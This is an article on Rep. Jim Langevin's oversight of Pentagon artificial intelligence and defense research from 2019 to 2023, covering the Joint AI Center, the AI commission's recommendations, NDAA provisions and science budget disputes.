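# Jim Langevin's oversight of Pentagon artificial intelligence and emerging technology, 2019–2023

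## Langevin's two subcommittees and the powers of their chair

Jim Langevin, a Democrat, represented Rhode Island's second district in the US House of Representatives from January 2001 to January 2023. For his last four years there, he chaired in turn the two House Armed Services subcommittees that oversaw military artificial intelligence (AI) and defense research. The Pentagon opened its first central AI office a few months before he became a chair and folded it into a larger one in 2022, so he oversaw it for nearly all of its existence. A national commission on AI also worked during those years, and Langevin helped turn part of its advice into law.

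Langevin became known for his work on cybersecurity. He co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus and sat on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress asked to devise a strategy against major cyberattacks, according to the biography *Jim Langevin* at Brown University's Watson Institute. *Jim Langevin's view from the Hill* (2019), a profile in the federal technology trade publication FCW, ranked him among the most influential voices on the subject in Congress. In 2007 and 2008 he had also chaired the Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on emerging threats, cybersecurity and science, which oversaw a department other than Defense.

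### The two subcommittees

Langevin became chair of the emerging threats subcommittee in January 2019, after the Democrats' victory in the November 2018 elections. He had been its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, for eight years. Progressive Charlestown's *Langevin to Chair Armed Services Subcommittee that Oversees Cybersecurity*, a local site's copy of his announcement, gives the subcommittee's remit, which ranged from cyber forces to counterterrorism but did not list AI separately. The Pentagon was already investing heavily in AI, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) put its unclassified AI investment at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and $927 million in fiscal 2020, with reportedly more than 600 active projects.

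Soon after the election, Langevin named cybersecurity, election security and the Trump administration's new military cyber strategy as priorities in an interview with Federal News Network. AI does not come up in the published version. By January he had added to these priorities, telling the trade publication Inside Defense that he also wanted the Pentagon to develop policies for using AI and produce a plan for modernizing its information technology.

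On February 3, 2021, the committee dissolved the emerging threats subcommittee and divided its portfolio between two new ones. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on intelligence and special operations. Langevin chaired the one on cyber and innovation, whose remit now explicitly included AI.

| | Emerging threats subcommittee | Cyber and innovation subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
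| Langevin's time as chair | 2019–2020 | 2021 to January 2023 |
| Remit | Science and technology; cybersecurity and the military's cyber forces; intelligence; special operations, irregular warfare and other sensitive missions; counterterrorism; work against weapons of mass destruction | Cybersecurity, operations and forces; information technology; science and technology; defense-wide research and development, except missile defense and space; AI policy and programs; electromagnetic spectrum; electronic warfare; software acquisition |
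| Senior Republican | Elise Stefanik, New York | Jim Banks, Indiana |

The committee's stated reason for separating intelligence from cyber was to give both subjects more attention, Defense One (2021) reported. Langevin and the full committee's chairman, Adam Smith of Washington, wrote in the House Armed Services Committee's *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress* that they wanted "a more targeted focus" on fast-moving technology. Workload was also a reason. The latest NDAA (National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy and authorizes spending for the US military) contained more than 70 cyber provisions, so many that the committee had to give them their own title, Federal News Network noted. Langevin told The Hill, in *Langevin hopeful new Armed Services panel will shine new spotlight on cybersecurity*, that the committee had to put staff and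 resources into cybersecurity.

Langevin had wanted a dedicated House panel on cybersecurity for some time, but other committees had resisted. He had complained to FCW that some 80 committees and subcommittees claimed part of the subject, a figure FCW repeated in *HASC adds cybersecurity subcommittee*. The 2021 reshuffle settled who handled cybersecurity within Armed Services but left the wider overlap in place.

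In its first weeks, the new subcommittee focused mainly on a Russian hacking operation that had got into much of the federal government through the software company SolarWinds. Langevin told The Hill that its roster filled faster than any other subcommittee's. AI was on his agenda from the start this time, along with recruiting technical talent, increasing research and development, building a general-purpose cloud for the Pentagon and securing supply chains. He also told Federal News Network that he meant to keep enacting the AI commission's recommendations. The subcommittee has continued after his tenure under a slightly different name.

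### What he inherited from 2018

Two bodies founded in the year before Langevin took the chair shaped most of his work on AI. One, the Joint AI Center (JAIC), was inside the Pentagon. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered its creation in a memo of June 27, 2018. GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research. According to the law firm Covington's (2018) account of the memo, Shanahan told the center to speed up the delivery of AI tools, spread their effect across the department and coordinate what the armed services were already doing. The center reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy.

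The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center did not control AI projects under $15 million, which stayed with the service or agency that ran them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Dividing $927 million a year evenly among 600 projects gives about $1.5 million each, so a large share of the Pentagon's AI work probably fell below that threshold. The center could offer these smaller projects shared data, tools and standards.

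The first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who shared a surname with the deputy secretary. He came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's pathfinder effort to apply AI to data collected by drones and other intelligence platforms. Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee on March 12, 2019, that he had been in the post for a little over two months, so he and Langevin started at about the same time.

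The other body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, began as a proposal by Stefanik, who chaired the emerging threats subcommittee in 2018 with Langevin as her ranking member. On March 20 of that year, she introduced a bill for an independent, yearlong commission, as Doubleday (2018) reported in *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*. BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists nine sponsors, including Langevin and two other Democrats. The House sent the bill to Armed Services and four other committees, but it got no further than a science subcommittee. Congress instead created the commission through section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018.

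According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), Congress told the commission to examine the risks of military AI, its implications for international law, the ethics of AI in national security, and ways to set data standards and encourage the sharing of training data. Langevin said the mandate also covered research investment and recruiting talent. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

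Section 1051 put the commission in the executive branch, but members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners. Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, welcomed the commission but held that those appointments kept it out of the executive branch under the separation of powers. He wrote that he would treat it as an independent entity. The people who appointed those 12 commissioners could also enact their advice, which helps explain why Langevin's subcommittees became a natural outlet for it.

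A second AI provision in the same act, section 238, required the secretary of defense to draw up a strategic plan and coordinate the department's AI work, as the think tank CNAS explained in *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018). So when Langevin took over, the Pentagon had a new office and a legal duty to plan, and a commission was about to start work.

### From a hearing to a law

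A subcommittee chair can call in Pentagon officials for questioning and write the first draft of part of a law, but cannot give the Pentagon orders. The emerging threats subcommittee's hearing of December 11, 2018 shows how far the questioning goes. Stefanik presided because Republicans still held the House. The witnesses were Deasy and Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering. The House Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019).

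Langevin recalled that at a June roundtable with industry he had complained of the Pentagon's "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI policy. He acknowledged that the department had made some progress since then, especially with the Joint AI Center, and asked how it divided AI work between the chief information officer and the research office. Porter said the department divided the work by time frame. The center would handle what the forces could use now, the Defense Innovation Unit would scout commercial technology a year or two out, and the research agency DARPA would take the hard problems that companies had no reason to solve. Deasy said the center had a staff of nearly 30 and that its first two projects were predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief.

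Then Langevin asked what the Pentagon was doing to ensure it owned the data collected under its authorities. Deasy talked about formats and cloud storage. When Langevin said this did not answer the question, Deasy conceded that it was too early and said the center would handle ownership case by case and write policy from what it learned. In a second round, Langevin asked about a common vocabulary for AI, but neither witness addressed it. After an hour, votes on the House floor ended the session.

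Members who run out of time can submit questions for the record, which officials answer in writing and the committee prints. Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, submitted one asking whether military recruits could work with AI. Deasy replied that the existing workforce and recruitment pipeline were "a critical shortfall" and that the department should build a workforce of several thousand people with AI skills, a figure that had not come up at the hearing.

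Langevin opened by commending Stefanik for the commission and saying he was proud to have joined her in the effort. She closed by saying she looked forward to working with him on AI in the next Congress. Within weeks they had swapped roles. Langevin, a Democrat, replaced Stefanik, a Republican, as chair, and the two continued to lead the subcommittee's work on AI.

An Armed Services subcommittee needs legislation to compel the department to act, and that means the NDAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the NDAA process. The president's budget request arrives around the start of February, and hearings follow. Each subcommittee chair then presents a subcommittee mark, a draft with policy text and funding recommendations for everything in the subcommittee's remit. Members amend it, vote, and send it to the full committee. The mark is where a chair has the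 most influence, because everyone else has to argue from the chair's text. In its May 2018 mark, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515* (2018), Stefanik's emerging threats subcommittee proposed a council to oversee the Pentagon's policy on AI and machine learning.

The full committee debates all the subcommittees' marks together, along with its chairman's draft on matters that cut across subcommittees. Members can offer amendments on anything they missed earlier or that lies outside the subcommittee's remit. An amendment that adds money for an item has often had to name a matching cut. The House may then consider hundreds more amendments on the floor.

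Many provisions require the Pentagon to report rather than to act. In the fiscal 2019 NDAA, Congress required reports comparing American and rival capabilities in AI, hypersonic weapons and other fields. The committee can also make demands in the report that accompanies its bill. This directive report language is not legally binding, but officials generally treat it as a mandate and comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on reading the NDAA. A chair can use it with little effort because the House never votes on the report's wording.

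The Senate writes its own bill, and the two chambers must agree on a single text, traditionally in a conference committee drawn mainly from the two Armed Services committees. Much of what a chair puts in a subcommittee mark can be changed or dropped there, so a provision in the mark is best read as a starting proposal. Thomas (2018), in *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, gives examples from the year before Langevin took over. The House had proposed training laboratory staff in commercialization and having the Pentagon assess its future need for scientists and engineers, and the negotiators dropped both. The House had also wanted to let the Pentagon withhold money from research groups whose members had joined talent programs run by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The negotiators instead agreed on an initiative to protect academic research, with funding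 limits for people who knowingly broke its rules.

The effort is worthwhile because the bill nearly always passes. Through fiscal 2025, Congress had enacted a defense authorization for 64 consecutive fiscal years, so members add measures that would stall on their own, as Stefanik's commission bill had. A recent example is the measure to rename the Pentagon. Trump made "Department of War" a secondary title by executive order on September 5, 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name (USAFacts, *Department of Defense or Department of War*). The House put the change into its 2026 defense bill, which it passed on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). The Senate had not yet approved its version. The House had passed the final fiscal 2019 bill by 359 to 54, in the calmer period when Langevin and Stefanik regularly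 worked together.

An NDAA, however, only authorizes programs and recommends amounts. The money comes from separate appropriations acts, which other committees write. *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi 2020) describes this two-step process as a norm that Congress developed over time, since the Constitution prescribes no procedure for using the power of the purse. When Trump signed the fiscal 2019 NDAA, Congress was still working on that year's spending bills. Authorized amounts have been a fairly reliable guide to later appropriations, but they don't determine them. In his long argument with the Pentagon over research budgets, Langevin could therefore write a higher amount into his mark and defend it through conference, but he still depended on another committee for the money.

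## Research budgets and the demand that policy keep pace, 2019–2022

Langevin argued for years with the Pentagon over its science and technology budget, which funds basic research (category 6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3). Category 6.4, which funds prototypes, falls outside that budget. At his subcommittees' science and technology hearings, Langevin complained that the department was spending more and more on prototypes while neglecting the research that later prototypes would depend on. He also complained that it was building new technologies without working out how it would use them.

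### The fiscal 2020 request

Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, testified at the March 28, 2019, hearing with the acquisition chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Congress had recently created Griffin's post by splitting an older job that covered both research and purchasing, so that one senior official could concentrate on future technology. The transcript, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for Department of Defense Science and Technology* (2020), opens with Langevin's hope that science would get as much attention as the number of fighters, ships and satellites the department buys.

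Langevin put the request at $14.5 billion, which was 2.7 percent of the department's base budget and 3.2 percent more than it had requested for fiscal 2019, or 1 percent more after inflation. Griffin put it at $14.1 billion, up 3 percent. The two men did not discuss the difference in the open session. Their growth rates imply fiscal 2019 figures of about $14.05 billion for Langevin and $13.7 billion for Griffin. The gap of $350 million to $400 million in both years suggests that Langevin counted some programs that Griffin left out, rather than that either man made an error.

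Langevin then said that the science budget had "effectively been shrinking for years", though his own numbers showed a small real increase that year. The claim holds only if scientists' and engineers' salaries were rising faster than general prices, and fast enough to use up the 3.2 percent. He said they were rising faster but did not say by how much.

Langevin's comparison of early research with prototypes was stronger. The department wanted $5.8 billion more for prototypes (budget category 6.4) than it had requested the year before, a rise of 27 percent, while research in the three earlier categories was to get about $450 million more. Langevin said he supported getting technology across the "valley of death", where working prototypes fail to become funded programs, but not by giving up early research.

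Griffin said he could not argue with the figures. He preferred to look at research, development and testing together, and that total was up 9 percent. He added that many scientists and engineers could work in any of the categories, so the department's talent was not at risk. Bruce Jette of the Army said his service had protected its research from inflation and was now making up for years in which it had sacrificed prototypes. Will Roper of the Air Force said that the end of the Cold War had left his service without a rival of equal strength, and so without the pressure to move advanced technology into new systems, and that it had let prototype money dwindle. He was putting $1.64 billion into prototypes to get hypersonics, lasers and AI out of the laboratory, and he expected the new programs to create demand for more research.

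Langevin replied that the department should not "eat our seed corn". AI illustrates the point well, because DARPA and the Office of Naval Research paid for foundational work on it in the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone could have justified it by a military need. Stefanik recalled Lisa Porter's testimony, at the December 2018 hearing, that 40 years of Pentagon funding for basic AI research was the main reason the United States still had a slight lead over China.

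Langevin also wanted the department to accept more failure in research. He acknowledged that its culture resisted this because failure kills people in much of what the military does. But he argued that researchers who avoided failure would never make large advances, and that Congress should protect those who failed quickly and openly and learned from it. Jette said the Army now told its developers to tackle the riskiest part of a project first and to plan points at which they could stop.

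Langevin and Griffin largely agreed about universities. Langevin said open academic debate conflicted with military secrecy but helped a free society invent faster than its rivals. Griffin wanted strict protection for as few areas as possible, competition everywhere else, and harsh punishment for theft. Stefanik was more concerned about foreign spying, and pressed Griffin on it again the following year.

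### Fiscal 2021 and the missing half-billion

For fiscal 2021 the Pentagon requested $14.1 billion, about the same as Griffin's figure for the year before. On March 11, 2020, Stefanik pointed out that Congress had added nearly $2 billion to the fiscal 2020 request (House Armed Services Committee, *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, 2021). That brought the enacted amount to $16.1 billion, so the new request was about 12 percent below it.

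The Army had done something similar. Jette told the 2019 hearing that Congress had added $1.3 billion to the $2.3 billion the Army requested for research in fiscal 2019. The Army then requested $2.4 billion for fiscal 2020. In both cases, the new request stayed close to the previous request rather than the total Congress had provided, so Langevin and his colleagues had to secure the extra money again.

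Langevin measured the fiscal 2021 shortfall against a lower standard, the previous request. He said the Pentagon's internal planning guidance had historically called for at least zero real growth in science and technology, meaning a budget that at least kept up with inflation. The fiscal 2021 request fell half a billion dollars short of that, and he asked Griffin how the department had abandoned its commitment.

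Griffin denied that it had. He said that the overall defense budget was not growing, that there were no bad programs left to cut, and that he had himself argued for more research money. By his account, the request raised the Army's science budget by 6 percent and the Navy's by 1 percent, kept the Air Force's level with inflation, and cut the central offices' by 4 percent.

The table gives a rough check of Langevin's half-billion-dollar figure by applying those percentages to the amounts the services had requested for fiscal 2020. It uses the $245 million cut Langevin cited for the central offices and Roper's statement that the Air Force request held steady at $2.8 billion.

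| | Fiscal 2020 request | Change for fiscal 2021 | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $2.4 billion | Up 6% | +$144 million |
| Navy | $2.3 billion | Up 1% | +$23 million |
| Air Force | $2.8 billion | Steady | $0 |
| Central offices | About $6.1 billion (implied) | Down 4% | −$245 million |
| Net change | | | About −$80 million |

At 2.2 percent inflation, the rate implied by Langevin's 2019 figures, keeping $14.1 billion level in real terms would have required about $310 million more. The department asked for about $80 million less, leaving a real shortfall of roughly $390 million. Langevin's figure of $500 million was therefore somewhat high for ordinary inflation. It would require costs to rise by about 3 percent a year. He may have used such a rate to allow for scientists' pay, but he did not give one at the hearing.

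Roper's account also undercuts part of Griffin's defense. If the Air Force request stayed at $2.8 billion, it fell behind inflation and lost about $60 million in buying power. Roper acknowledged the problem, saying that with nuclear modernization, the new Space Force and a new command network to pay for, "sometimes, the innovation voices did not win at budget closeout". He shared Langevin's concern that cutting basic research, though harmless in the short term, would erode the base for later inventions.

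He did say that the Air Force had substantially increased its classified research, which the public totals leave out, so those totals may overstate the decline in research funding. Langevin said the Air Force had cut both basic research and advanced technology development by about 8 percent, but Roper later wrote that the request increased advanced technology development.

At the same hearing, Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, asked why the Missile Defense Agency's work on more powerful lasers had been cut to nothing. Griffin said he had personally wanted to pursue it, but it was a large program that would not field a weapon within a year or two, and the department needed the money elsewhere. Langevin complained that the Pentagon reasoned this way about research in general.

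### Whether more money would help

On February 23, 2021, the new cyber and innovation subcommittee began its work by hearing from three outside experts. Langevin repeated that the department almost always gave up growth in research to field mature technology. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation Opportunities and Vision for the Science and Technology Enterprise* (2021), the witnesses mostly identified a different main problem.

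Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary of defense, said new technology was plentiful because of investments that the country had to maintain. She said the hard part was getting it into military programs while the armed forces still needed ships, aircraft and ground units for current missions. Victoria Coleman, who had recently led DARPA, said the military's technological advantage was eroding because companies outside defense now invested more than those within it, rather than because the government had cut defense research. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said technology companies needed government contracts that could grow into lasting programs more than they needed government investment.

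Langevin asked whether splitting the old research and purchasing job had worked. Fox welcomed the greater attention to science but worried that the split had created barriers to adoption. Coleman said it had caused "almost a fracture" between inventing technology and buying it. As an example, she said that developing software in short sprints was of little use if the Pentagon took decades to buy it.

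This testimony weakens the idea that a bigger science budget would by itself give the military better equipment. It does not refute Langevin, since he was concerned with technology 20 or 30 years away and Fox wanted research funding to continue. Fox also pointed to Congress's part in the budget squeeze. In a written answer after the hearing, she recalled that Congress had forced the Pentagon to keep A-10 attack aircraft and Navy cruisers it had tried to retire early to save money.

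When Langevin held his next hearing with Pentagon officials on May 20, 2021, the new Biden administration had not yet sent Congress its fiscal 2022 budget request, so the witnesses could not discuss amounts. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2021), Langevin again said that the science budget had lost buying power over the past decade. He now had a clear example of the value of early research, because defense research money from five to ten years earlier, including a DARPA investment in Moderna, had helped make the messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19 possible.

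Barbara McQuiston, the acting under secretary for research and engineering, agreed about the vaccines and called basic research imperative. Philip Perconti, the Army's research chief, said the Army's science budget was still at zero real growth, keeping pace with inflation, and he hoped it would continue to do so.

Langevin also asked whether the Pentagon's budgeting process needed a larger review. Perconti said planning took about two years, and that as a laboratory director he had had to start important work five years before it appeared in the budget. He wanted money that laboratories could direct to new ideas within the year, with quarterly reports to Congress. Kristen Baldwin of the Air Force wanted more freedom to move money between budget categories, and Joan Johnson of the Navy later asked in writing for a trial fund with no budget category. These changes could help projects cross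 the "valley of death" between research and fielding, but they could also make it harder for a subcommittee to see when the Pentagon was moving money from research to prototypes, the kind of evidence Langevin had used to make his case in 2019.

### Powers the laboratories left unused

Besides funding the Pentagon's laboratories, Congress had given them legal authorities meant to improve their research workforce, buildings and equipment. In 2019, Langevin counted almost two dozen such authorities from the previous three NDAAs and was disappointed that the department had barely used many of them.

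Langevin singled out section 233 of the fiscal 2017 NDAA, which let each service's acquisition chief waive internal rules for its laboratories. As far as he knew, only the Navy had used it. James Geurts, the Navy's acquisition chief, said in a written answer that 12 initial changes and others that followed had cut contract processing times by 30 percent and saved 354,000 processing days.

The other services' answers were less impressive. Griffin wrote that officials had approved 12 changes for the Navy and six for the Air Force, while the Army was still proposing its first. Jette wrote that the Army had set up a fast approval process in June 2017 but that many waivers were pending. Griffin did not think better incentives would help, because higher commands were prohibiting laboratories from using the powers Congress had given them.

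The laboratories also needed repair. Langevin cited a 2017 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, which found that most laboratory directors could not maintain their facilities to a reasonable standard. Geurts said the Navy's laboratory buildings were 61 years old on average. New laboratories had to compete for construction money with buildings that combat units needed immediately. In 2020, Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee in writing that the services had 126 unfunded requests for laboratory construction.

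In 2021 Perconti reported that Army laboratories had hired 600 civilians in the previous year through direct-hire authority, which skips much of the usual federal hiring process. They made up 58 percent of the laboratories' new scientists and engineers. The Army had also started 82 renovation projects worth $64 million. Perconti asked Congress to raise the $6 million limit on a single project because the laboratories needed larger ones.

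### Writing the rules while building the technology

Langevin also demanded that the Pentagon set policy for a technology while still developing it, an approach he called concurrency. His definition of policy covered doctrine, training and plans for using a weapon, as well as legal and ethical limits. In 2019 he cited AI as a warning, telling the House Armed Services Committee that the government had worked on it for more than half a century, yet Congress had still needed to create the AI commission to speed up work on a policy and a strategy. He did not want the same delay with the other technologies in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, especially hypersonic weapons and lasers, which raised many political questions of their own.

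The witnesses in 2019 agreed in principle but favored learning by use. Griffin said his office was meeting more often with the Joint Staff, the officers who help plan how the military fights, so that each side knew what the other wanted and could offer. Geurts argued that giving sailors equipment was the fastest way to discover which policies it needed. His example was Sea Hunter, an experimental ship that had sailed itself from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. Jette, however, had seen soldiers receive new equipment without a good idea of how to use it and end up no better off.

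Langevin said that doctrine mattered as much as capability, and that the military had to use new technology responsibly. Trials come late for his purpose, because by the time sailors are testing a laser, engineers have made most of the choices that a policy might have changed. Trials still expose problems that nobody foresees in planning.

He then got the demand into law. According to Langevin, the fiscal 2020 NDAA directed the department to develop policies for using and deploying its priority technologies and to consider how they would contribute to new security strategies. He described the provision in nearly the same words as his March 2019 request.

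At the House Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2020, Langevin asked Griffin what the department needed to do to carry this out. Griffin said he could not answer that day and would reply in writing. Langevin thought the basic answer was obvious and told Griffin, a former head of NASA, "This doesn't seem to be rocket science." Griffin said he did not disagree, but that such a detailed question deserved proper attention.

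In his written answer, Griffin agreed that concurrency was critical and laid out three steps. His office would first draw up a roadmap for each technology, showing how it would mature and reach the forces. It would then work with the Joint Staff and the services' training centers to align policy and training with the roadmaps. It also planned to give troops prototypes early so that they could refine how they would use them. The last step came close to what Langevin wanted, but the second did not, because policy would still wait for the technical plan. Griffin gave no dates and did not name an official responsible for the policies.

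In the same budget review, Griffin's office had also decided to end the Minerva Research Initiative, which paid university social scientists to study subjects such as China's technological rise and the human side of cyber threats. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat on the subcommittee, asked how the department could develop its policies without that research. Griffin replied that the review had freed money for quantum science, biotechnology, AI and 5G. Minerva survived, and in May 2021 McQuiston told the subcommittee that it was one of the ways the department worked with social scientists.

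## The AI commission's early advice and the Joint AI Center, 2019–2020

Congress also used the fiscal 2020 NDAA to watch the Joint AI Center more closely. Section 260 required the Pentagon to report on the center twice a year. Section 256 required a strategy for teaching service members about AI and a plan to carry it out. Shortly before he retired in 2020, the center's director, Jack Shanahan, called this "one of the cornerstone projects" for the year ahead, according to the trade site MeriTalk. The department released the strategy that September. The provisions gave Langevin's subcommittee more information but gave the center no new power over the armed services.

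### What the center could not see or control

In the fiscal 2019 NDAA, Congress had also required a study of the Pentagon's readiness for AI. Shanahan hired RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to do it. RAND interviewed 102 people, 59 of them from the Defense Department, between April and August 2019. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019), RAND concluded that a central AI office was the right idea but that the department had not given it the visibility, authority or resources to do its job.

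The center had trouble identifying the AI work it was supposed to coordinate because spending was scattered across the department under many names, often inside larger programs such as weapons or business software. Spending figures varied widely. The only figure for AI-specific activity in RAND's public report was $15 million. The Congressional Research Service had put AI investment for the same year at $927 million, and the center's own budget was $242 million.

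The center also lacked authority. In October 2019, too late for RAND to consider, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Norquist made its director the senior official for coordinating the development and demonstration of AI. Even then, the director could offer the services guidance but could not direct them or control their AI spending.

RAND offered two remedies. Congress could give the center legal powers over the services' AI budgets and personnel, though that would reverse its recent efforts to return control of weapons buying to the services. Alternatively, the services could strengthen their own AI offices, whose heads would sit on a council that the center's director chaired but did not control. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, also recommended five-year plans with measurable goals and regular reviews of all the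 department's AI investments. Such reviews would have addressed the visibility problem without giving the center new powers.

Breaking Defense cautioned that the center had commissioned the RAND study, which mainly recommended strengthening the center. The Pentagon's inspector general, who had no such stake, gave RAND's assessment some support. In a June 29, 2020, audit (Department of Defense, 2020), the inspector general credited the center with hiring staff, setting objectives and adopting ethical principles, but found that it had to do more to meet the responsibilities Congress had given it.

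### From recommendation to law

The AI commission's final report was not due until March 2021, but the commissioners decided to publish advice every quarter so that Congress could use it in the annual budget and defense bills. The first set, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), came out in March 2020 and ranged from research funding and computer chips to cooperation with allies. The longest list of recommendations concerned the workforce. The commissioners believed that the government would make little progress on AI unless it could recruit technical staff and recognize the skills of those it already had.

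Langevin and Stefanik each turned part of this advice into an amendment for the full committee's debate on July 1, 2020. The amendments appear in a collection published by the House Armed Services Committee (2020). Langevin's contained five provisions:

- a steering committee on emerging technology;
- AI training for the human resources staff who hire technical specialists;
- unclassified workspaces for people waiting for security clearances;
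- a trial of judging job applicants partly on portfolios of their work;
- online AI courses that staff could take in their own time, with up to a day's leave as a reward.

Stefanik's package contained four provisions, on part-time research jobs for professors and students, microelectronics, responsible purchasing of AI, and staff exchanges with AI companies. Langevin counted 11 provisions in the House bill based on the commission's recommendations, so at least two came from outside these packages. One was probably an amendment by Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, to test and reward programming skills, a step the commission had recommended.

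The House passed its bill in July by 295 to 125. The two chambers then negotiated a final text, which became law on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), a copy of the enacted AI provisions, shows how three of the recommendations changed.

| Commission's advice | House version | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| A steering committee led by the deputy defense secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the second-ranking national intelligence official | Langevin: mandatory, with the Pentagon's own intelligence chief in place of the national official | Section 236: optional, with seven named Pentagon officials, ending in October 2024 |
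| The Joint AI Center's director should report to the defense secretary | House bill, outside the two packages: the same | Section 232: reports to the deputy secretary for two years, with an option to continue |
| The Pentagon should check whether it has the expertise to buy AI responsibly | Stefanik: an assessment and a written report to Congress | Section 235: a broader assessment, but only a briefing to Congress |

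The final version weakened the steering committee proposal the most. The commission wanted the committee to make senior leaders act on technologies that the department might otherwise neglect, and Langevin's amendment would have created it. Under the final wording, the defense secretary "may" establish one but does not have to. The final version also gave national intelligence officials no role, but Congress added one the following year.

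The new reporting line was a bigger gain. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, praised Dana Deasy, the chief information officer who had overseen the center until then, but argued that a chief information officer should focus on cloud computing, data and networks while the center focused on uses of AI. Chrissy Houlahan pointed out that the secretary could have moved the center without a new law but had not. The commission also wanted a three-star officer with operational experience to keep leading the center, but section 232 sets no rank for the director.

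Section 232 also partly addressed the visibility problem by giving the Pentagon 180 days to issue regulations ensuring that the center could find, obtain and reuse the services' data and AI models. Section 233 created a board of outside advisers for the center. The House amendments had instead referred to a board of directors, which would have carried out Stefanik's assessment of AI purchasing.

The center also gained its own authority to buy technology. Section 808 let it spend up to $75 million a year on new contracts through fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the $290 million the Pentagon had requested for it in fiscal 2021. It also got an acquisition executive and at least ten staff, drawn from the department's existing workforce. The provision came from the House bill, and the Senate, which had no equivalent, accepted it with changes, according to *Acquisition Authority of the Director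 of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, a copy of the text and the negotiators' explanation on the contracting site Wifcon. The summary of the commission's March recommendations does not mention buying authority, but the provision addressed one of the weaknesses RAND had described.

Most of the workforce provisions survived in some form, including the training for human resources staff, the portfolio trial and the part-time jobs for professors. These changes would be gradual. Langevin's original training plan, for example, called for 20 percent of the relevant staff to finish the course in the first year and another 10 percent each year until the total reached 80 percent, which would take seven years.

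Langevin later counted 13 provisions in the final act that were based on the commission's advice, two more than he had counted in the House bill. The number is a fair sign of the commission's influence, but an optional steering committee and a binding change to the center's chain of command each count as one provision. None of the provisions on the center gave it control over the services' AI budgets, which was the stronger of RAND's two remedies.

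### The hearing on the commission's work

Before the negotiations began, Langevin's subcommittee questioned four commissioners on September 17, 2020. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). In his first question, Langevin suggested that restricting foreign researchers "seems to play right into China's hands", because China regarded talent as central to its technological progress.

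Eric Schmidt, the commission's chairman, agreed. He said he had been surprised by how many of the best AI papers produced in the United States had Chinese graduate students among their authors, and that American research would suffer without them. If they went home, he argued, they would found companies that competed with American ones. He gave no figures and did not address the risk that some of these students might pass research to a foreign government.

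Langevin then asked which areas of AI research had too much money and which too little. Schmidt said that none had too much and that the main shortage was in infrastructure. Large companies had the computing power and data to test new ideas, but small firms and university researchers often did not. He wanted a National AI Research Resource to give them access to both. The same defense act included a task force to plan the resource, as part of a wider national AI initiative that Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, had proposed as an amendment to the House bill.

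The commission had also recommended doubling federal spending on AI research outside defense to $2 billion in fiscal 2021. NSCAI noted that federal funding for computer science had risen 12.7 percent over five years, while tenure-track university posts in the field had grown 118 percent. The commissioners proposed no total for the Pentagon's own research, saying they needed more time to study how the department set its priorities. They generally expected the existing budget to cover their defense proposals. Their early advice therefore did little to support Langevin's argument for a larger science and technology budget.

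In a second round of questions, Langevin asked what Congress had most clearly left undone. Schmidt, Work and Jose-Marie Griffiths, who led the commission's workforce project, all put the workforce first. Mignon Clyburn, the fourth commissioner, cited funding. She and Schmidt also promoted two larger ideas from the commission's second set of recommendations: a digital service academy whose graduates would owe the government five years of civilian work, and a reserve corps of technologists who would work for the government 38 days a year.

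### Keeping foreign scientists

Langevin already had a bill to address his first question. He and Stefanik had introduced the *National Security Innovation Pathway Act* on June 18, 2020, to give selected foreign scientists and engineers a route to permanent residence. Under the bill (U.S. Congress, 2020), applicants could qualify by working for an American employer on technology important to national security, by doing Pentagon-funded research at an American university, or by having expertise in a technology that the Pentagon considered critical.

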